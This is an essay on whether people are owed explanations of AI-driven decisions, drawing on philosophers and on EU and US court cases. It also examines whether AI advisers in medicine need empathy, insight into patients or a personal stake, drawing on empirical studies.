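Suppose a bank refuses loans to anyone whose estimated risk of failing to repay is above 20%, and its AI system estimates that risk at 30% for a group of applicants. Even if the estimate is exactly right, 70 of every 100 applicants in the group would have repaid. Each of them has good reason to ask what put her in the group and whether she belongs there.

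If a bank refuses someone a loan, an explanation could help her. The bank may have recorded a missed payment that she made, and she may be the only person who can notice the mistake. If the record is right, she can work out what to change before she applies again. If she thinks the bank should not count missed payments at all, she can argue against the rule. Reasons can also show whether the bank is using its power over her properly, which may matter to her even if she still doesn't get the loan.

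### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a moral right to explanation because they need it for what she calls informed self-advocacy. They must be able to influence the rules they live under, adapt their conduct to those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. In Kafka's *The Trial*, Josef K. can do none of these things because officials arrest and execute him without ever telling him the charge. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a complex, proprietary model to rate its teachers and used the ratings to decide whom to fire, but the teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why.

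Vredenburgh holds that a right must protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. She thinks a right to explanation meets this test in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and much of the credit market. In her view, there is no such right when little is at stake.

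Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need more than evidence that something went wrong. Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a father who could do this, and they would also need to know why the employer considered the test relevant to the job. Otherwise they could not tell that there was anything to object to.

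A detailed explanation for each person would be expensive, while a general one might be useless to a layperson. Vredenburgh proposes that decision-makers describe their rules in general terms and give the reasons for them, and that people get free help from experts. Caseworkers in Indiana used to provide such help, but after the state automated its welfare decisions, people who received a "failure to cooperate" notice could no longer phone someone to find out which signature or document was missing.

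Knowing the general rule behind a decision can be enough to expose a mistake, as Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows. The government looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefits. Averaged over the year, her income comes to 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so the system would count her as earning while she claimed, and the government would demand money back. Once she knows the rule, she can use her payslips to show that she owes nothing, without knowing anything else about how the system handled her case.

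This works because the rule was simple. Nobody can state the rule that a large neural network follows, and a simplified version may be wrong about the case in dispute. Vredenburgh accepts that the right she defends sometimes forbids opaque systems. If a high-stakes decision imposes a harm or withholds something people are entitled to, they must be able to find out how to comply with the rules. She allows vaguer explanations when an institution hands out benefits that people compete for, as long as all competitors are equally well informed. US law makes a similar distinction. Lenders must give the main reasons whenever they refuse credit, while employers have to justify a hiring practice only when there is evidence of discrimination.

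### Explanations owed to the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from power instead of the individual's interests. He imagines a state that makes good decisions but whose citizens cannot find out how it makes them or who authorised them. He argues that this state would not be legitimate. In his view, power must serve good ends, follow proper procedures and be held by people with a right to it, and citizens must be able to tell whether it meets the last two conditions.

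Lazar gives the example of a town that secretly picks 100 residents at random to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of the choice. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her any authority because she cannot show that anyone appointed her.

He argues that a reasonably competent citizen should be able to learn, without understanding the mathematics, which rules and data an AI system uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse its decisions, and who authorised its use. In the Robodebt case, such an explanation showed that the government had applied a rule it had no right to apply.

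The two arguments support different duties. Lazar holds that decision-makers owe explanations primarily to the political community, so they could meet much of this duty by explaining the system as a whole. He allows that a person may have no complaint of her own about a decision that was right on its merits, although the public does. Vredenburgh's argument is therefore more useful to the loan applicant. Lazar's is also most convincing when applied to those who govern others, such as public agencies and the largest online platforms. One small bank among many hardly governs anyone, though a credit agency whose scores every bank uses comes closer.

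### Should better outcomes win?

Alex John London argues that in medicine, whether a treatment works matters more than whether anyone knows why. The same seems true of AI decisions. If an unexplained system makes better decisions, requiring explanations will hurt some of the people the requirement is meant to protect.

Lazar answers that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. He also thinks medicine is a special case, because researchers can test treatments in trials and patients have good reason to trust doctors, whose interests mostly match their own. A bank's interests often conflict with the applicant's, and nobody can run a trial of whether a particular defendant would have reoffended. The patient with the narrowed spine is also free to decline the operation, while the applicant has no choice about being refused.

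The comparison with a dictator shows that accuracy isn't all that matters, but not how much of it to give up. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) treats making algorithms understandable as a duty that other duties can outweigh. Accuracy may come first in a diagnosis and speed in an emergency, and a full explanation of a hiring decision might reveal private information about applicants. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg are more sceptical. They argue that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a summary of their article by the research group MINT.

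But the objection usually compares systems by their first decisions, before anyone can correct them. Suppose an opaque system wrongly refuses loans to 50 of 1,000 applicants and a readable one wrongly refuses 60. If knowing the reasons allows 20 of those 60 to correct a mistake in their records and get the loan, 40 remain wrongly refused. The opaque system would match this only if 10 of the 50 people it wrongly refused got their decisions corrected without knowing the reasons.

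### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The main European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost ten euros a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The customer, whom the judges call CK, complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the assessment.

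The authority relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. If a decision with serious effects is based solely on automated processing, the person affected is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In most such cases she can also give her own view, contest the decision and have a human step in. Whether this amounted to a right to explanation was disputed for years. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts, Goodman and Flaxman said in 2017 that it did. Wachter and colleagues disagreed, partly because the regulation mentions an explanation only in its preamble, which is not binding. Selbst and Powles thought the rights together required explanations in practice.

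Dun & Bradstreet told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It then went to court and argued that its method was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this explanation did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at her score. But the Vienna city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new. CK then sued the council.

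There were also signs that the agency had given her false information. The score it had sent her indicated very good credit, yet it had assessed her as unable to pay ten euros a month. An expert appointed by the Vienna court said she needed to see the data the agency had used, its formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To check this information, she would also need a list of scores the agency had calculated in the same way in the six months before and after hers.

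The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice recognised a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The right's main purpose is to let her give her view and contest the decision, so she has to be able to understand the explanation. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

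The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) mentions one suitable method, telling people how far different data would have changed the result. If CK learned that she would have got the contract with a different address, she could check whether the agency had the right one, and she could object to being judged by where she lives. Most customers would not have thought to do either if they had been given only the formula.

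Somebody still has to check that the simple explanation is true, and an expert may need the formula for that. Companies that claim a trade secret must therefore show the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see, so CK may never see the formula. The Court of Justice also barred national laws that, as a rule, deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Twelve days after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to make its members aware of it.

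### A secret score in a criminal sentence

Nine years earlier, an American court had allowed more secrecy in a case with far more at stake. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending by comparing a defendant with a group of similar people. It rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

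Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept the weights of the factors secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, because he could not check how the program calculated his scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). He could see the scores, check the 21 questions and answers about his record, and argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong. The trial judge had also given independent reasons for the sentence and said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

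Loomis could thus correct the facts but not dispute how the program used them. He could have objected if the report had wrongly listed twelve earlier arrests, but neither he nor the trial judge could find out whether the program gave arrests too much weight. An expert witness testified that judges did not know whether COMPAS compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

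The Wisconsin Supreme Court did restrict the use of such scores. They may not determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. Reports that include them must also warn judges that:

- the weights are secret;
- nobody has yet validated the program for Wisconsin's population;
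- some studies have raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful with a score of eight out of ten, but not whether to treat it as a seven or a four. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that all seven judges agreed on the outcome, although the program's developer had said he did not design it for sentencing. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

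CK relied on a right of access to personal data and Loomis on the constitutional right to due process, so the two rulings don't contradict each other. Still, the European solution would have met part of Loomis's complaint, because a judge could have had an expert examine the weights in confidence, without disclosing them to Northpointe's competitors.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

CK's right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice held in an earlier case, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can count as such a decision if others rely heavily on it. But the person affected may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR if an official or employer gives real thought to the case and uses AI as one source among several.

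Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations make about them on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring, education, welfare, policing and the courts. Article 86 does not cover the critical infrastructure systems on that list.

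She has to ask the organisation that used the system, such as the bank, not the company that built it. The bank then owes her a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Other laws can restrict this right. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so customers like CK would still use the GDPR.

The explanation may be less informative than it sounds. An employer could tell a rejected applicant that software ranked her fortieth and that only the first twenty got interviews. This describes the system's role and the main element of the decision, but not why she came fortieth. Article 86 would probably not help the patient with the narrowed spine either, because she decides about the operation herself and the Act mostly deals with medical software through product safety rules instead of Annex III.

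It is also unclear whether anybody can use the right yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The new timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, sets 2 August 2026 as the general start date, with some exceptions. Article 86 is not one of them, but the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk do not start until 2 December 2027.

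An applicant whom an employer rejected in December 2026 could argue that Article 86 already applies and that the employer's software is on the list. The employer could reply that the list has no effect without the classification rules, so no system on it is legally high-risk yet. The employer's reading fits the wording better, since Article 86 requires a high-risk system and the classification rules exempt some systems on the list. But that reading would mean the right existed for sixteen months without applying to anything. Until a court or the legislators settle the question, people cannot count on Article 86. Many would not know to invoke it anyway, because the duty to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them has also been postponed.

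### Real reasons and approximations

Another objection to explanation rights is that people expect the real reasons for a decision but get approximations. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) share Cynthia Rudin's distrust of explanations that a second method produces after the decision. They argue that such explanations often cannot help people plan, reveal the actual reasons or justify blame. Unlike Rudin, they accept that readable models are sometimes less accurate, and they want lawmakers to address that trade-off openly.

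The ruling in CK's case makes this problem urgent for companies that use neural networks. A complete description of the network would be too complex to count as an explanation, but a simplified one might not describe the procedure "actually applied". The method the Court of Justice suggested avoids this dilemma because it does not require a simplified model.

Babic and Cohen's argument about planning is stronger. In the earlier lending example, the lender could truthfully tell the refused applicant that without the missed payment she would have scored 55, ten more than she needed. But if she waits two years for the missed payment to disappear from her record, and the lender meanwhile raises the threshold to 58, it may refuse her again. She can rely on the explanation only if the lender also tells her how long its rules will stay the same.

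The applicant would mostly want to blame the people who chose the system. To do that, she would need to know what they had been told about its errors, which she could not learn from any explanation of the model.

Human officials can hide their real reasons too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that explanations of a public agency's decisions should give the actual reasons, not a justification written afterwards to discourage appeals. It adds that courts have had little success enforcing this when people write the explanations, because judges cannot see officials' reasoning.

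### Audits, published principles and a second review

Even a true explanation helps only people who have the time and knowledge to act on it. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to information gives people the illusion of a remedy. They want more attention to measures that don't depend on individuals, such as impact assessments and agencies that act on users' behalf.

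Audits can find problems that no explanation of a single decision could reveal, however accurate. Under a rule of thumb that Vredenburgh mentions, US regulators become suspicious of a hiring process if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. Suppose an employer's software selects 50 of 100 men for interview and 35 of 100 women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the employer would have to justify its method. But a rejected woman could not learn from the audit whether the employer should have interviewed her.

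Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, would use such figures to decide when companies must reveal more. They see decision-makers, including many private ones, as agents who are supposed to act for the public but may put their own interests first. These agents often defend secrecy by saying that competitors would copy the system or applicants would game it. Either claim may be true, but both are also convenient excuses for hiding a bad system. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want authorities to look first at error rates, which companies can disclose without revealing trade secrets or helping anyone cheat. If the errors fall much more heavily on one group, or are mostly of one kind, the law should presume that the company must disclose more unless it can show otherwise.

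For example, a bank might wrongly refuse 20% of the applicants who would have repaid and wrongly approve only 2% of those who would not. The bank may be protecting itself at the applicants' expense, since a bad loan costs it more than a lost customer. But nobody sees whether refused applicants would have repaid. The bank could find out by lending to a random sample of them, but it would lose money on some of those loans. Error rates are therefore a less convenient first step in lending than in fields where the outcome becomes known whatever the decision.

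Disclosure can also differ by audience. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish between the people affected, the wider public and competitors, because these groups would use the information for different purposes. For instance, an applicant could learn which facts counted against her, while only a regulator could see the full design.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that opacity weakens legitimacy, by which he means people's acceptance that those with power over them use it rightfully. Even accurate decisions seem arbitrary to people who cannot understand the reasons for them. If explaining every decision is not feasible, Abiri would accept substitutes. Institutions could publish stable principles that state what a system is for and what it will not do, send short letters with reasons when the consequences are serious, and offer a predictable way to have a decision reviewed.

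Abiri defines legitimacy by what people believe, so institutions could achieve it without deserving it. In the Dublin experiment on court rulings, even explanations that contained nothing about the case made people less inclined to appeal. If a bank wrongly refused an applicant, a courteous letter might have the same effect. Independent audits are a useful safeguard because they check the decisions themselves.

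A second review by a person helps only if the reviewer can get information the system did not have. A bank employee who sees the same score and has two minutes for each case will mostly confirm the decision. If the applicant sends a statement showing that she made the payment, the employee has a reason to change it. But she will send the statement only if she knows that the payment counted against her, so a second review cannot fully replace an explanation. Vredenburgh says that people cannot use an explanation to overturn a decision without an appeals process, and that an appeals process achieves little if people don't know whether to appeal.

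AI could make the expert help she recommends cheaper. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that the system that explains an agency's decision could also tell claimants what further evidence would strengthen their case, which deadlines apply and how to appeal. The paper also calls for safeguards against manipulation by the agency, which has an interest in receiving fewer appeals. For example, an independent advice service could run the system.

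## Does good advice need insight into the person advised?

An advice service can tell a claimant which document is missing without knowing much about her. But the right advice on an operation depends on what the patient wants and fears, so sceptics say an adviser needs psychological insight. This can mean several things. Mind-reading, as psychologists use the word, is working out what someone believes, wants and fears from what she says and does. Fellow feeling is being moved by her situation, for example by sharing some of her worry. Lived experience is knowing from one's own life what pain, loss or risk is like.

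Insight into the person advised affects the quality of advice most directly. Suppose back surgery has a 70% chance of ending a patient's pain, a 20% chance of changing nothing and a 10% chance of leaving her worse off. If ending the pain counts as a gain of 1 and ending up worse counts as a loss of L, then, ignoring recovery, the operation is worth having when 0.7 − 0.1L is greater than zero, which means L is less than 7.

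The patient wants to walk to the shops again, and for her L might be 3. Another woman with the same scan looks after a disabled husband. She can do this in pain but couldn't if she got worse, so for her L might be 10. The surgeon should advise the first woman to have the operation (0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4) and the second not to (0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3). A system that predicted the outcomes perfectly but had no information about the husband would give one of them bad advice. If the true chance of success were only 60%, the right advice would stay the same for both.

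Empathy can lead the surgeon to ask one more question and make the patient more willing to answer and to accept the advice, even though it is not part of this calculation. It can also make a surgeon too eager to operate because the patient's pain upsets her. A surgeon who has had the operation herself can describe the first weeks afterwards, which helps the patient judge what it would involve. But if her own operation went well, she may make it sound safer than it is.

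### The case that AI lacks what matters

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that medicine needs empathy and that AI can never provide it. They accept that AI may become good at recognising emotions, but clinical empathy, as they define it, also requires the clinician's own emotional response to guide her as she imagines what a particular patient is experiencing.

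Studies have found several benefits when doctors empathise with their patients. Patients reveal more of their history to doctors who seem attuned to them, so empathy can improve the diagnosis as well as the patient's mood. Patients follow only about half of medical recommendations as given, but are more likely to follow them if they trust the doctor. That trust depends a good deal on whether the doctor seems genuinely worried when describing something worrying. Cancer patients who felt their doctor empathised with them coped better with the diagnosis and sought treatment and support more actively.

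According to Montemayor and colleagues, people recognize that a friend is sad because her sadness affects them and guides what they imagine, not because they compare her face with their own when they are sad. Montemayor and colleagues argue that a machine can only draw conclusions from outward signs. They compare a machine that reads emotions without sharing them to a psychopath, who can use the same skill to manipulate people.

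One could reply that an imitation of empathy is good enough if it has the same effects. Montemayor and colleagues answer that such a system would help patients only by accident, because it does not intend to help. This answer is weak, because if a hospital tested a system in thousands of conversations and found that it responded well to distress, its success would not be an accident.

Montemayor and colleagues' worry about deception is more serious. A patient with dementia might believe the machine cares about her, and any comfort she got would then rest on a false belief. A patient who knows she is talking to a machine is not deceived, but they doubt she would benefit in the same way, since the benefits depend on feeling that somebody is worried about her. They admit that this needs testing. They also say the clinician does not need any special inner feeling as long as the patient feels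 understood. The clinical part of their case therefore depends on how patients respond to AI, which is an empirical question.

*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* objects that requiring AI to feel holds it to a stricter standard than health care normally uses. Clinicians usually define empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, and AI could plausibly do both. How much more a patient needs may depend on the setting. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes an AI care assistant, which only has to help, from therapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness, where patients need to feel truly cared for.

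A related argument appeals to lived experience. *Why care resists coding* argues that care rests on mutual vulnerability, which a system without first-person experience cannot share. The paper objects mainly to AI that replaces clinicians in dealing with patients, and accepts AI that assists clinicians who remain answerable. Montemayor and colleagues similarly say that people know from shared experience what matters in a situation. The argument is most plausible for advice on how to live, such as whether to leave a marriage or give up work to look after a parent. A friend who has looked after her own parent, and used to say "I'm managing" when she had stopped going out, may recognise what the phrase means when someone else says it.

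However, few spine surgeons have had spine surgery, so patients would have to distrust most of their doctors if good advice required having had the same experience. In a weaker version of the argument, the adviser needs only the general human experience of pain and fear. That adviser would still have to learn the rest from other people's accounts, and a language model has learned from far more of these than any surgeon has heard. What it learns from them may still leave something out. The studies described below don't settle this, because none compares advisers who have been through something with advisers who have only read about it.

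### The fear of being treated as an average patient

Many patients worry that an algorithm will overlook what is different about them. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, called this worry uniqueness neglect. In their experiments, people were less likely to use health care from an automated provider than from a human one, and would pay less for it.

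Several of the experiments tested whether uniqueness neglect explained the resistance to AI. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted it more strongly. The resistance disappeared when Longoni and colleagues described the AI's care as personalised, when people were choosing for someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision.

In three further experiments, people chose between two providers for skin cancer screening, assessing a possible emergency, or implanting a pacemaker. The first provider was always human, and the second was either another human or a computer. People rated their preference on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers meant a preference for the second provider. Longoni and colleagues concluded that people resisted AI even when it performed better.

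Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, read the same data differently. People preferred the human if both were equally accurate, but preferred the computer if it was more accurate:

| Service | Computer slightly better | Computer much better |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Assessing an emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Implanting a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

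All six averages are above 4. People preferred a better computer, but less strongly than they preferred a better human. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that they had meant people resist medical AI when all else is equal, and that this resistance is one consideration among several. On that reading, the two sides hardly disagree. The surgeon and the AI system advising the patient with the narrowed spine are right about equally often, and in that situation people prefer the human. If the system had a clearly better record, many people in her place would choose it.

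The experiments show what people fear, but not whether the fear is justified. Calling a system "personalised" removed the resistance without any change to the system. The fear has some basis, since people did much better than AI on atypical images in the *Nature Medicine* study of skin diseases. But doctors also sort patients into groups. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Study Points to Cognitive Bias in Medical Decision-making* describes research led by Anupam Jena, which found that heart attack patients who had turned 80 two weeks earlier were less likely to get bypass surgery than those who would turn 80 in two weeks. Few patients change much in a month, so some doctors may have been responding to the number 80. However, PBS's *How the psychology of a $4.99 price tag* reports that George Tolis, who directs bypass surgery at Jena's hospital, did not find the analysis detailed enough to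 tell whether he should worry.

### What tests of mind-reading measure

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others think and feel "theory of mind". *CogToM* (2026), one of the broadest recent tests of this ability in language models, has more than 8,000 questions of 46 kinds, all checked by experts. Its developers are interested in skills such as recognising that a remark about a room's temperature may be a request to close the window. They tested 22 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and found that scores varied considerably. They concluded that the models' theory of mind differs from that of humans in fundamental ways. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1 and may do better.

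Earlier research mostly used variants of a children's story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket understands that Sally has a false belief. Michal Kosinski reported that language models came close to human performance on such stories, but Tomer Ullman found in 2023 that trivial changes, such as making a container transparent, could lead a model to the wrong answer. GPT-4 did better, but *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that in one large test it showed human-like patterns on many tasks without being consistent.

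These tests measure whether a model can draw the right conclusion from a short text that contains everything it needs. The patient's surgeon has a harder task, because the patient may mention her husband only in passing and there is no known correct answer to check against. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether models can plan and act so that others come to hold a particular belief. An adviser could use that skill to correct a patient's misunderstanding, but also to manipulate or flatter her. A high score is no evidence of fellow feeling, since working out what someone believes doesn't require caring about them.

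### Whose replies seem more empathic?

In experiments on empathy, people usually rate written replies. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), people imagined painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they chose whether to read a reply from a person or from an AI model (GPT-4o in the first two studies), then received the kind they chose. In the first three studies, they chose the person 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies higher. In the second study, they rated the AI's replies 0.83 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale and thought more effort had gone into them.

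The size of this lead depends on who writes the human replies. Undergraduate research assistants wrote them in the first two studies. The third used replies from trained crisis responders and people researchers had picked for their empathy, and the AI's lead fell to 0.18 points. The third study also included happy events and took its AI replies from an older model, GPT-4, so the better writers may not explain the whole change. Readers in all these studies knew who had written each reply, so their ratings reflect both the words and the effect of knowing the source.

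Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, separated these effects. They used 65 medical questions from an online forum, each with one reply from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 people read one question and one reply, and imagined that they had asked the question. The reply's label named the true author for some people and the wrong one for others. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

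| Actual author | Label | Empathy | Trust in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Physician | 3.65 | 3.94 |
| ChatGPT | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 2.76 |

Labeling a reply as a chatbot's lowered trust by 0.36 points, regardless of who wrote it. People trusted replies written by ChatGPT 0.82 points more than those written by physicians, whichever label they saw. The wording therefore affected trust more than twice as much as the label did, and people trusted correctly labeled ChatGPT replies more than correctly labeled physician replies.

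But the physicians were answering strangers on a forum, and their replies seemed hurried. Trained coders, who did not know who had written each reply, rated how hurried it seemed on a scale from 1 to 3. The physicians averaged 2.42 and ChatGPT 1.11. Part of ChatGPT's advantage may therefore be that it is never short of time, which benefits patients but is not the same as insight into them.

A warm reply can also miss what the patient is afraid of. In an example from Ruben and colleagues, a 28-year-old who might have a narrowed aorta had read that people not treated in infancy live to 35 on average. The physician explained that the figure describes people who never get treated, and promised the patient that he would not suddenly drop dead. ChatGPT called his anxiety understandable, described the condition and suggested a mental health professional, but did not mention the figure. One example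 doesn't show whether physicians or ChatGPT usually understand patients better.

Other researchers have looked more closely at the label. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described an emotional experience and received a reply written by AI. They found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed that a person had written them. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared emotion and care. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), a smaller study of 272 people using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, also found a clear label effect. The effect was significant for sharing feelings and for concern, but for understanding it was smaller and could have been due to chance.

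This pattern fits the distinction between mind-reading and fellow feeling. A correct account of why a patient is frightened is just as correct if a machine wrote it. But "I feel your pain" is true only if somebody feels something. People who value that sentence less once they learn that a machine wrote it may be responding sensibly, and a hospital that hid the source to keep its ratings high would be deceiving them.

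Reviews of research on AI medical replies mostly cover older models. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 studies from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, AI was rated significantly higher for empathy, and the other two both concerned dermatology. In the studies they could combine, which all used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, AI's average advantage was about two points on a ten-point scale. But the raters judged only text, without faces or voices, and were often doctors, students or others standing in for the patients who had asked. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, pooled four studies, got a similar result, and found no study that directly assessed long-term trust.

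Rating a single reply also does not test the benefits that Montemayor and colleagues list. It cannot show whether a patient will tell her doctor about an embarrassing symptom, or whether she will still be taking her medicine months later. Patients may sometimes disclose more to a machine than to a doctor. *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, quotes one person who finds some subjects hard to talk about because of past trauma, but also another who would keep things from a human doctor "for risk of being judged".

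### How well doctors know what patients want

Doctors do not always understand their patients, so it would be unfair to compare AI with a surgeon who does. In *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), Albert Mulley, Chris Trimble and Glyn Elwyn argue that doctors have to diagnose patients' preferences as well as their diseases, and often get the preferences wrong. Fierce Healthcare's *Doctors often misdiagnose patient treatment preferences* gives one of their examples, a study in which doctors thought that keeping the breast was the top priority for 71% of patients with breast cancer. The true figure was 7%. If the doctors had applied their estimate to 100 patients one by one, they would have been wrong about at least 64.

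These doctors could feel for their patients and knew something about illness and fear, but they still did not know what their patients wanted. They may have imagined what they would want themselves, much as people do when they think they understand how a judge decides. Montemayor and colleagues would say that this is not empathy, because empathy means imagining the situation as the patient would experience it. That is a fair defence of the ideal, but patients have to deal with actual doctors, who can fall short of it. The figures are old, and doctors may since have become better at asking patients what they want.

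In the other example, 40% fewer men with benign prostate disease preferred surgery once they learned about the risk of sexual problems. An adviser who had known exactly what they wanted beforehand would have recommended operations that many of them no longer wanted once they knew more. Patients often form their preferences while they learn about the options, so a good adviser has to inform them and then ask again.

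A chatbot with plenty of time might be good at working out what a patient values. A direct test would have doctors and AI systems talk to the same patients, predict what each patient values most, and compare the predictions with what well-informed patients choose. The studies described here instead tested the ability to infer characters' mental states in invented stories, and whether people feel that a reply is empathic. They provide no evidence that AI has fellow feeling, and they don't show how much lived experience improves advice.

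The sceptic is partly right that good advice about the spine operation needs insight into the patient. Somebody has to find out how bad it would be for her to end up worse off, but the adviser who predicts the outcome need not do this. The hospital's system could estimate the chances, and former patients could tell her what recovery was like. She could then say what matters to her, and the surgeon could check that she has understood the risks. This works less well for someone who cannot say what she wants, or who has just learned that she is dying and mainly wants another person to be with her.

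## Does an adviser need something to lose?

Sceptics about AI also want an adviser to have a personal stake. A surgeon who recommends a needless operation risks her reputation and her licence, and may feel guilty. This gives the patient a reason to think the surgeon believes her own advice, a reason the hospital's AI system doesn't provide.

In the operation case, the surgeon's stake adds less reason to trust her than it seems to. She and the system have been right about equally often, and any effect her stake has on her advice already shows in her record. A patient who treats the stake as a further reason to believe her counts it twice. A stake matters more when clients have no record to go by, or when the record may stop being a good guide. For example, the company could change its system next month, which might make the system's record less useful, but the surgeon would still have her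 licence to lose.

### Self-interest as a reason to trust

Russell Hardin based his "encapsulated interest" theory of trust on such interests. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes the definition from his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*. On this account, a patient trusts her doctor because she thinks he wants their relationship to continue and so has his own reasons to take her interests seriously.

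This fits a family doctor who hopes to keep a patient for thirty years. It fits the spine surgeon less well, because she may operate on a patient once and never see them again. She wants to keep the goodwill of the doctors who refer patients to her, but this protects the patient only if those doctors hear how the operation went.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He values the relationship and looks after most of their interests, so Hardin would have to call him trustworthy. The women would disagree if they knew his reason. The encyclopedia concludes that Hardin's account seems to describe only reliability. Baier and Jones would likewise call a surgeon at most reliable if she advised patients well only because she feared a penalty. *Trust, Distrust, and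 Power*, a chapter in a book Hardin edited, reports that some scholars deny he describes trust at all, but it rejects one version of this objection as oversimplified.

If the patient only wants to know whether to follow the advice, reliability may be all she needs. But the employer example also points to a practical problem. The employer's interest in keeping the women protects them from open mistreatment, because they would leave, but not from anything they never find out about. Likewise, an adviser who wants to keep a client has an incentive to avoid only the mistakes and tricks that the client would notice.

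### When a penalty deters bad advice

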